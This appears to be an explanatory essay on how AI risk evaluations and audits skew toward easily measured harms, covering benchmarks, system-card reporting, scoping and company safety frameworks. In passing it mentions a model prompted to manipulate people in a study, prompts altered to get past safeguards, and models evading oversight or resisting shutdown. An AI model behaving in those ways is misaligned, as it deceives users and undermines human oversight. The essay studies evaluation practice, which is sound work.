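# Why AI risk evaluations drift toward the harms that are easiest to measure

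## Evaluations, scope and harms that are hard to measure

An AI evaluation is a planned test or study of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their models before and after release, and so do government institutes, universities and nonprofit groups. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use them to compare models. Others are more like experiments or field studies, with human participants. An evaluation suite is the full set of evaluations that a developer or tester runs on a model. Developers usually publish results in a system card, a report released with the model.

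No evaluation suite covers every harm. A developer may test whether a model writes insults about a religious group but never test whether people who rely on it for three years get worse at their jobs. Testing takes money and staff time, so evaluators have to choose which harms to test, and ideally they would omit only the less important ones. But they may choose partly by how easily they can measure a harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from research on prejudice in language models. Openly hostile statements about a group are easy to spot, and developers can train a model to avoid them. The same model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to detect. A policymaker who acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect this subtler problem.

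Other fields use the term "scoping" for the stage at which assessors decide which possible effects to study, and "scoping bias" for a systematic tendency to leave out certain effects for reasons other than their importance.

### How a harm enters an evaluation suite

For a system card to include a result for some harm, someone has to list the harm, define it, find or build a test, run the test and publish the result. A harm can drop out at any of these steps.

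*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 risk categories that earlier researchers had distilled from 74 frameworks and 1,725 documented risks. A developer's own list is usually shorter. Developers often list the gravest risks in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which severe risks the company tests for and how it will respond to the results.

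People sometimes leave a harm out of scope because they can't measure it. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose that safety engineers, who have traditionally dealt with physical damage, should also consider psychological harm. They leave out systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, partly because including them would stretch the idea of safety too far and partly because existing methods cannot identify or analyse them. They cite other researchers' view that such risks are in some sense "non-testable" from a model's outputs, and assign them to the wider field of ethical AI. This division of labour is coherent, provided that someone in that field studies these risks.

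The next step is to define the harm. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a sequence from the social sciences, in which researchers narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, build an instrument to match it, and only then take measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for instance, they might pick certain groups and certain linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals, and have people count the patterns in a model's outputs. Turning a concept into something that can be observed and scored is called operationalising it. Much of the concept can be lost in the process. In one of their own projects, the list of patterns left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues also note that feasibility and cost lead researchers to revise the definition. The harm then stays on the list under the same name, but the evaluation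 no longer covers all of it.

Evaluators then need a test, and using an existing one is cheaper than building a new one. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe the usual predefined prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Of these benchmarks, 143 rely on single, isolated exchanges with a model, so they cannot detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. Benchmark scores are also only proxies for what matters. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

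Having a test doesn't guarantee that anyone runs it. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) held ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or meet a regulator's demand. Another said that companies stay silent about environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad.

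Results can also stay private for better reasons. When a US government agency tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal sensitive nuclear information, the company did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The test became public anyway, but an outsider who reads only system cards generally cannot tell whether a harm went untested or was tested without the results being published.

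### Four sources of difficulty

"Hard to measure" lumps together several problems that have little in common, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Manipulation is hard to measure because definitions of it differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Under this definition, the process is harmful even if the target ends up no worse off. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Testers can apply the study's definition by counting manipulative moves in a model's messages, but to apply the Act's standard they have to find out what happened to people.

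Akbulut and colleagues tried to capture both sides in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of slanted information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, which in one task involved money. In some chats the researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In others they gave it a hidden goal and let it choose its own method, but told it not to deceive.

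The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds. Two reasonable ways to measure "manipulation" could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. The researchers acknowledge that their outcome measure also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. And because no ethics board would let them inflict serious harm on participants, they had to use small stakes as a proxy for large ones.

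Loss of skill is easier to define but hard to measure because it is a diffuse harm, spread so thinly over many people or a long time that no single output or event shows it. Every answer a model gives may be correct and useful while the person asking slowly forgets how to work without the model. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) observe that assessing such effects, unlike most other harms, may require following a user within and across conversations.

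The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study that Budzyń and colleagues ran at several centres. After the software came into routine use, experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. The result can be read either way even though the study had real patients, real doctors and a clearly defined outcome, and a developer a few weeks from a release date doesn't have time to run even that study.

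Other harms are hard to measure because the evaluator lacks access to the necessary information, so their measurability depends on who is trying to measure them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk on its own, so Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, for help. The pay of data workers, the people who write and label training examples, is a simple concept, but outsiders lack the information to assess it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on how developers' data workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have, but Reuel and colleagues stress that only developers can report on such labour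 with authority.

Finally, some outcomes are too rare or too terrible to observe. Nobody can run a trial in which a model helps to start a pandemic. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. A vehicle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

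Testers therefore measure something earlier on the pathway, the chain of causes from a model's behaviour, through its use, to an effect on people. They might check how well a model answers questions about laboratory methods. Evaluators commonly make this substitution for other harms too. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of measures used in AI ethics, describes a significant gap between where evaluators measure and where harms occur. But the pandemic case suggests that even an outcome no one can observe may get plenty of testing if evaluators accept a proxy for it.

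### Difficulty, likelihood and severity

Experts may judge a harm to be serious and plausible even when nobody can measure it. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands. It is hard to imagine a benchmark task that would show this happening. The experts gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Weapons and cyberattacks, for which testers can at least set a model concrete technical tasks, were rated 3.49 and 21.0% on the same measures. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

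"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The percentages summarise beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues report that they match forecasting platforms only to within about a factor of ten, so they are more useful as a rough ranking than as forecasts.

Even the ranking may favor harms that are easy to measure. Saeri and colleagues caution that some experts may have focused on the damage that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to loss of skill, ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The severity scale might have missed something. But only experts in a given risk rated its severity, so the difference might also mean that people worry more about risks outside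 their own specialism. Being hard to measure is also no evidence that a harm is grave.

### Scoping in environmental and health impact assessment

Other professions have had decades of practice at choosing what to study. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, which the law usually requires before officials approve the project. It normally starts with screening to decide whether the project needs an assessment, followed by scoping to choose which effects, places, periods and alternatives to examine. Assessors then describe existing conditions, predict the effects and judge how significant they are, propose ways to reduce them, and write a report for officials and the public to review. After the decision, monitoring should show whether the predictions held. Health impact assessment (HIA) examines how a policy or project is likely to affect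 people's health and which groups it affects. Its usual steps are screening, scoping, assessment, recommendations, reporting and monitoring.

In both, an effect that assessors drop at scoping is unlikely to receive any later attention. According to Mulvihill's *Scoping*, EIA began formally in the United States in the late 1960s, and for about a decade assessors tended to study everything, often inconclusively, and gave officials huge reports that left them no better informed. Scoping was meant to fix this, but Mulvihill says its main effect since then has been to narrow assessments, especially where a "closed" process limits the questions and keeps the public out. More open scoping takes in a broad range of views early enough to change the questions. In AI evaluation, listing and defining harms serves much the same purpose as scoping.

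### Skew and drift

The claim that evaluations favour measurable harms has two parts, skew and drift, and one could be true without the other. Skew means that, among harms of equal severity and likelihood, evaluators test the more measurable ones more often. Drift means that this skew grows over time.

Suppose experts judge twenty harms equally severe and equally likely, and rate ten as easy to measure and ten as hard. A suite that covers eight of the easy harms and three of the hard ones has a skew of 50 percentage points (80% minus 30%). If the next year's suite covers nine easy harms and four hard ones, the skew is unchanged, but coverage (the share of the listed harms for which the suite supplies evidence, together with the quality of that evidence) has improved. If it instead covers nine and two, the skew has risen to 70 points, which is drift.

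Raters must judge how measurable a harm is without checking which benchmarks already exist. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that toxicity attracted interest early, and that researchers have since put major effort into datasets and methods for it. If raters count a harm as measurable because tests for it exist, the claim that evaluations skew toward measurable harms becomes true by definition.

The clearest evidence against skew would be a comparison of matched harms in which the hard-to-measure ones got as much attention as the easy ones, or more. Neglect of easily measured harms would also count against it, and environmental impact may be an example. Developers used to report it fairly often, so they evidently can, but Reuel and colleagues found that such reporting dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Even if the skew exists, ease of measurement may not be the cause. Regulation or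 commercial interest could fully explain it if lawmakers and customers happened to care most about the harms that are easy to score.

To show that evaluations are drifting toward easily measured harms, researchers would need to compare coverage on at least two dates, using the same list of harms and the same standard for what counts as testing. If the gap in coverage between easily measured harms and difficult ones stayed level or shrank, that would be evidence against drift. So would repeated cases of developers adding difficult harms to their evaluations, as Google did when it published results on manipulation in the Gemini 3 model card. An increase in benchmarks for easily measured harms would not establish drift on its own, since tests for difficult harms might be multiplying just as fast.

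Changes in what developers disclose complicate any such comparison. Wan and colleagues report that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index changed its questions and added companies between those years. If developers publish less, a harm can disappear from system cards while developers still test for it as before.

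## How to audit evaluations for missing harms, and what audits have found

An audit of coverage compares a list of harms with a body of evaluations. Auditors have to decide which harms to list, what to count, how to grade what they find, how to check their own coding and how much weight to give each harm, and any of these decisions can change the result.

Audits differ in what they count, so findings that seem contradictory can both be right. In 2025, one team sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the risks they address, using categories from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The team found more than 50,000 questions about bias. Reuel and colleagues read the reports that developers released with 186 models, along with 248 later sources such as academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by score). They found that two-thirds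 of the developers' release reports contained no bias evaluation. Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks by method.

### Choosing the list of harms

The list is the audit's denominator. If a harm isn't on it, the audit can't find that harm missing.

Reuel and colleagues used seven dimensions from a 2023 taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and others: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They rejected other taxonomies because some were too detailed to apply to hundreds of documents, some treated social impact as a single item, and some covered only a model's behaviour.

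The second half of the taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues chose covers effects on people and society, including loss of trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. They set this half aside because such effects depend on how people deploy a model, and they were studying models before deployment. That was sensible for their purpose, but it meant they could not identify a harm such as power centralisation as a gap.

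The Code of Practice categories have the opposite emphasis. They consist of 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and nine propensities, or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias and "hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact). They have no category for carbon emissions or the pay of data workers. Bias is one of the few harms on both lists, so the two audits can't confirm or refute each other on most subjects.

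Auditors may also have to decide which detailed categories count towards each harm. The Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the auditors drew those links themselves. Because they counted hallucination and bias as part of harmful manipulation, they found that about 88% of questions were relevant to it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Someone who saw only the 88% figure would think manipulation was the best-tested of the four risks, even though very few questions test for it directly.

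The same thing happened on a smaller scale with loss of control. Of the 844 questions assigned to that risk, 813 came from the category "misalignment with human intent". Most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix rather than a list of harms. The matrix, a risk-management tool, classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. They classed 170 benchmarks as tests of "known knowns", meaning familiar risks with preset triggers. A typical example is a sentence template into which testers insert the names of different demographic groups. Another 33 tested for new forms of an anticipated risk, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one got past a model's safeguards. Five covered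 problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, such as models performing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two tested for wholly unforeseen behaviour.

This approach can't identify which harms are missing, but it detects a weakness that a checklist would overlook. A suite may test for every harm on a list and still contain only the prompts that its designers thought of.

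Even with a good list, matching benchmarks to it takes guesswork. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks they cover. For the other 138, an auditor has to infer the scope from the questions and scoring rules.

A good list will therefore have more entries than the auditor expects to find evidence for. The 24 categories used by Saeri and colleagues would be a reasonable start, since they came from a broad review of documented risks rather than a catalogue of available tests. If some categories are outside the audit's remit, the auditor can keep them in the results and mark them "not assessed", because deleting them would make coverage look better than it is.

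### Choosing what to count

Auditors can count benchmarks, questions, reports or individual test results. Counting questions produces large numbers and precise percentages, but it gives longer tests more influence.

Of the 194,955 questions, 115,700 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and 58,492 from BBQ, which tests for stereotypes about social groups. Together they supplied 89%. TruthfulQA, which was designed to detect falsehoods by eliciting common misconceptions, supplied 790. MMLU therefore had about 146 times as much influence as TruthfulQA on the overall percentages, although it was designed to test knowledge.

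The ranking of harms here depends on whether each question or each benchmark counts equally. When all the questions are pooled, about 54% concern hallucination, 29% bias and 19% unreliable performance. (A question can belong to several categories.) When each benchmark counts equally, the average shares are 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and about 17% for bias. Bias ranks second in the pool because of BBQ, where 93% of the questions are about bias. In every other benchmark, the share is at most about 7%.

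The auditors found 31 questions about offensive cyber capabilities, 17 about CBRN capabilities, and none about evading human oversight, self-replication or carrying out AI research. These capabilities account for a tiny share of the questions however one weights the benchmarks.

The audit's findings depend on which benchmarks it included. The auditors picked six that developers often cite in their public documentation. Most of these test general knowledge and reasoning, so we should expect them to contain few questions about building weapons. The auditors knew that companies also use specialised, often confidential evaluations from outside groups such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, but left these out because they aren't part of the standard public record.

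This result therefore supports only the claim that the general benchmarks developers like to quote provide almost no evidence about cyber offence, CBRN weapons or loss of control. That matters if a developer offers those scores as proof of safety, but the result doesn't show that developers fail to test for these risks.

Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but they did so because those evaluations cover subjects, such as biosecurity, that are outside the seven dimensions. Both audits therefore excluded specialised tests for catastrophic misuse. Someone who combined the two might wrongly conclude that nobody tests models for biological risks, which the excluded reports cover.

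For developers, Reuel and colleagues counted releases. They combined everything a company published at a model's launch into one report, so a developer got no extra credit for repeating a result in a blog post, a technical paper and a press release. They also counted several sizes of a model released together as one release.

Reuel and colleagues counted third-party evaluations separately for each model, so a study that tested ten models could add ten entries. In all, 231 sources produced 2,719 entries, about 12 each. Popular models attracted more testing, so the totals partly reflect which models outsiders wanted to study. Sensitive content accounted for 1,388 entries, just over half. Some of that lead may come from the search, which used five terms for sensitive content, including the very broad "harm", and two for data and moderation work, "moderation" and "labor". Still, a narrow search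 seems unlikely to explain why data work had no entries.

Yu and colleagues limited their search differently. They looked for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and kept those that introduced a benchmark. This would exclude an experiment with human participants, like the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, or a study that followed doctors for several months. The audit can therefore reveal problems with safety benchmarks, but not whether someone has studied a harm by other means.

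Yu and colleagues stopped collecting benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. They seemed to reach this point after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. Qualitative researchers often sample this way to find out what kinds of practice exist, but the method is less suited to estimating how common each kind is. The 170 benchmarks with preset triggers make up 81% of this sample, but their share of the whole field may differ. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as a rough guide.

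### Grading depth as well as presence

Reuel and colleagues scored reports from 0 to 3, because an auditor who records only whether a subject appears would count a sentence saying that a company "checks for bias" the same as a full account of a bias experiment. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly or repeat it. They adjusted the rules for environmental impact and financial costs, so that a developer could score 1 by stating technical details, such as the type of chip and the training time, that a reader might use to estimate them.

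Using the published missing rates and quarterly scores, we can separate whether the 186 release reports cover a harm from how thoroughly they cover it. The last column gives the number of third-party entries for comparison.

| Dimension | Reports scoring at least 1 | Average score, all reports | Average score where above 0 | Third-party entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive content | 93 | 0.91 | 1.83 | 1,388 |
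| Financial costs | 86 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65 | 0.72 | 2.05 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 0.70 | 2.15 | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 | 0.28 | 1.63 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 0.12 | 1.53 | 0 |

Sensitive content ranks first by both presence and average score, and data and moderation labour ranks last, with only 8% of reports mentioning it. The order in between depends on the measure. Financial costs rank second by presence but fifth by average score, because most developers who addressed them gave little more than technical details. Bias ranks higher by average score than by presence, because fewer developers reported on it but those who did were more thorough than on any other subject.

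In this audit, developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap was also large on six of the seven dimensions in a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as country, date and type of organisation. There were no third-party evaluations of data labour to compare.

Part of that gap, however, comes from the scoring method. A developer got a 0 for every dimension it didn't mention, whereas an outside researcher who tested only for bias got a score for bias and no zeros for the other six. The release reports averaged 0.56, and 873 of their 1,302 scores were zeros. Without the zeros, the average rises to about 1.7. So a little over half of the gap between the release reports and the third-party evaluations comes from dimensions developers didn't mention, and the rest comes from less detailed reporting on the ones they did. A rule requiring developers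 to address every dimension would help with the omissions, while a template for better reports would mainly help with the lack of detail.

Some developers fill gaps after release. Reuel and colleagues found 191 scores in reports published later, and these tended to be more detailed. But OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, when many people had already decided whether to use it. An auditor should record the date of the evidence as well as its depth.

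Another limitation of the 0–3 scale, which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures how fully someone has described a test, not the quality of the test. A developer could earn a 3 by meticulously describing a badly designed experiment.

The six-benchmark audit shows how much this can matter. It assigned 88,648 MMLU questions to hallucination because it counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model that picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice exam may not know the answer, which is different from inventing a court case in a legal brief. TruthfulQA contributed only 738 questions to the same category, although they were much better suited to measuring hallucination. The audit also listed 9,502 questions under the ability to process several kinds of media, but most of them contained only text. Some described a diagram in words.

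Yu and colleagues also checked features more closely tied to quality, and found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. Without such distinctions, a benchmark can report its method in full and still count a mild insult and a death threat as equivalent failures. Only 79 benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

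It makes sense to give each harm two grades, one for how well the evaluator documented the test and one for how close the test comes to measuring the effect on people. The second grade matters because many AI ethics measures focus on a model's outputs and neglect users' experience and wider social factors, as Yu and colleagues note, citing *Measuring What Matters*. A detailed study of how often a model flatters its users would get a high grade for documentation but might get a low one as evidence about long-term dependence.

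### Checking that coders agree

Someone has to decide whether a paragraph about bias should score a 1 or a 2. If another reader would often choose a different score, small differences between the scores for different harms mean little.

Reuel and colleagues had 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research assign the scores, and two people independently scored 390 items. They gave the same score to 333 of these (85%) and came within one point on 375 (96%). The team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for release reports and 0.83 for later sources.

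They also found that, for most dimensions, the disagreement had more to do with particular items being hard to score than with some volunteers being stricter than others. Training can help a strict volunteer score more like the others, but an ambiguous item needs a clearer scoring rule or a discussion.

This level of agreement is easily enough to separate sensitive content from data labour. It leaves more doubt about the difference between unequal performance and bias, whose average scores are about 0.01 apart. Errors also have a larger relative effect on rare subjects. If coders missed a vague mention of data labour in five reports, the true share covering it would be 11% instead of 8%.

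Human coding wasn't practical for 194,955 questions, so the auditors had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign the categories. They compared its choices with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The auditors describe the first as substantial agreement and the second as almost perfect.

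But the sample is a weak check on the audit's most striking result, the count of only 31 offensive cyber questions. If such questions are that rare, the sample would probably contain none. The model could fail to recognise every one of them and still score well, because its score would depend almost entirely on common categories such as hallucination and bias. The count may well be about right, and even a count several times higher would be small. An auditor who wants more confidence can add known examples of rare harms to the sample and check whether the model recognises them.

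Yu and colleagues tested their coding scheme on ten items, discussed their differences and revised the rules. One author then coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. They settled disagreements by discussion but didn't publish an agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often two people would independently put a benchmark in the same part of the matrix. The distinction between a familiar risk and a new form of it seems especially open to interpretation. Moving a few benchmarks across that line would hardly alter the overall picture, but it could easily change the bottom two categories, which contained only five and two benchmarks.

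### Weighting the result

An auditor who calculates an overall score as a simple average is choosing to weight every part equally. Reuel and colleagues averaged the seven dimensions, so disclosing the cost of training a model counted as much as testing whether it leaks personal data.

The choice of which categories to average affects which developers look good. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, had an overall average of 0.61, ahead of Anthropic's 0.51. Its lead came from reporting on environmental costs, financial costs and privacy. It scored 0 on sensitive content, while Anthropic scored 1.33. If the average covered only bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, Anthropic would lead by 1.07 to 0.50. Neither ranking is wrong, since they cover different sets of categories.

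One way to make the choice explicit is to give each harm a weight $w_i$ for its importance and a score $s_i$ from 0 to 3 for its evidence. Weighted coverage is then

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a suite scores 3 on toxic language, 1 on privacy and 0 on loss of skill. With equal weights, its coverage is 4 out of a possible 9, or 44%. If experts judge loss of skill to be four times as important as each of the other two harms, coverage falls to 4 out of 18, or 22%. Since people will dispute the weights, auditors should also publish the unweighted scores and try several sets of weights to see whether the conclusion holds.

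None of the three audits weighted harms by severity, but Yu and colleagues show how weights can change the meaning of an individual test result. They built a small benchmark of conversations in which simulated US teenagers described mental-health problems, then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot, how common each problem is and how severe it is. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, so a conventional leaderboard, without these weights, would show them tied.

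ChatGPT reached many more teenagers than Claude, with an estimated platform share of 59% against 3%. After accounting for reach, severity and how far the responses fell short, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large. The figure depends on several rough assumptions, including how often teenagers seek this kind of advice. It also relies on scores from an automated grader, which matched an expert's exact judgment on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The estimate doesn't measure how many teenagers came to harm. But no plausible adjustment would make exposure to the two products equal, and the tied failure rates don't reflect that difference.

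The same method is much harder to apply to harms that lack a failure rate. An auditor can give power centralisation a high weight, but the method will multiply that weight by an evidence score of zero.

### Comparing one year with another

For judging drift, Reuel and colleagues provide the longest series, and they conclude that developers' reporting has declined, particularly on environmental costs and bias.

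Yearly averages of their quarterly scores show how the subjects diverged. Environmental costs averaged 1.71 in 2022, 0.58 in 2023, 0.65 in 2024 and 0.23 in the first three quarters of 2025. Bias fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Sensitive content fell less over the same period, averaging 0.92, 0.95 and 0.81. Data and moderation labour was already low and fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

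The decline for bias is less certain than the one for environmental costs. In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the series, the average for bias jumped to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the average for environmental costs stayed at 0.18. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so one or two thorough reports could account for much of the rise in bias.

The companies releasing models also change from year to year. If several new developers publish very short reports, the average will fall even if established developers haven't changed theirs. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same company, which gives better evidence that companies changed what they report. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early OPT and Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent release in the data. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar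 declines.

To detect drift, an audit should follow a fixed group of developers. It should also have the same people regrade some of the older reports, because graders may become stricter as they get used to better reporting.

### What the audits agree on

The audits all found that evaluators concentrate on a narrow range of problems, most of which they can observe in a model's answer to a prepared prompt. Sensitive content is the most common subject of evaluations by both developers and third parties. Hallucination dominates the questions in popular benchmarks, and most safety benchmarks use preset triggers for familiar risks. Evaluators pay far less attention to what happens around the model, such as who labelled its training data, and to behaviour that appears only when a model acts with some independence.

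They also suggest that developers don't always use the tests that exist. BBQ alone offers more than 50,000 questions about bias, yet 125 of the 186 release reports included no bias evaluation. BBQ covers only nine protected characteristics, from a mainly Western perspective, but a developer that wanted to report something about bias could have used it. For data and moderation labour, by contrast, Reuel and colleagues point to a lack of reliable methods as well as a lack of disclosure.

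All three audits relied on public material, so they could have missed private tests. None covered slow effects on people, such as dependence or loss of skill, in any depth. Reuel and colleagues explicitly excluded these effects, and the other two audits examined only benchmarks.

None of the audits graded harms by how easy they are to measure, so none directly tests whether evaluations favour the easier ones. Developers can count their own data workers and know what they pay for computing power, yet they report little about either, so measurability may not explain why sensitive content is at the top of the table and data labour at the bottom. Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues gave several reasons for the gaps, including difficulty of measurement. To compare that explanation with the others, an audit would need independent ratings of how hard each harm is to measure.

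## How company and government rules decide which harms are tested

Some developers explain in their safety frameworks why they test for one harm and not another. These frameworks are policies on severe risks, and METR first proposed policies of this kind in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Governments have since written their own rules, which partly overlap with the companies' rules.

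When a company's framework lists a harm, it usually also sets a threshold, a level of capability at which the company has promised to act. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. If Astra had instead been alarmingly persuasive, no threshold in the same framework would have applied, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework the year before.

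### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains an unusually explicit test for deciding which capabilities to watch. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the framework's cyber threshold to Astra.

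OpenAI calls the capabilities it watches most closely "tracked categories". It measures them for each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

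A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a chain of causes from the capability to severe harm. It is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It is "net new" if people couldn't already bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools available in about 2021. OpenAI considers scale, cost and the type of attacker when judging whether a risk is net new. For instance, states have long been able to make biological weapons, but a model that enabled someone with basic technical training to do so would create a net new risk.

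A harm meets the measurability criterion if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A harm that nobody can observe can therefore meet it, provided that a model's capabilities are a good proxy for the harm. For example, to assess the risk of biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information about five stages of making and using such a weapon, from the initial idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory.

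Harms that depend mainly on how people use a model are less likely to meet the rules' criteria for testing. A doctor who relies on an AI tool to spot growths might lose that skill whether the tool is mediocre or excellent, so testing the tool's ability could reveal little about the loss of skill. Power centralisation depends partly on who owns the models and what the law lets the owners do, so no test of a model alone would track it closely.

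OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes damage that is both gradual and repairable. Suppose reliance on AI causes 200 million workers to lose skills worth $1,000 a year to each of them. The total loss of $200 billion a year would arguably be severe under OpenAI's definition. But it would arrive gradually and many of the workers could retrain, so OpenAI wouldn't track it even if an excellent test existed.

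Slow harms can still qualify if nobody could undo them. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". Power centralisation might also be irreversible if the people who gained power could entrench themselves, but it would probably still fail the requirement that a harm be measurable.

Slow harms also tend to be hard to measure, so readers often can't tell from the tracked list alone which criterion kept a harm off it. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. The version Meta published in February 2025 required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't explicitly require a risk to be measurable, yet it covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which is almost the same short list as OpenAI's. Meta's staff may still have found it easier to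 think of risks they knew how to test.

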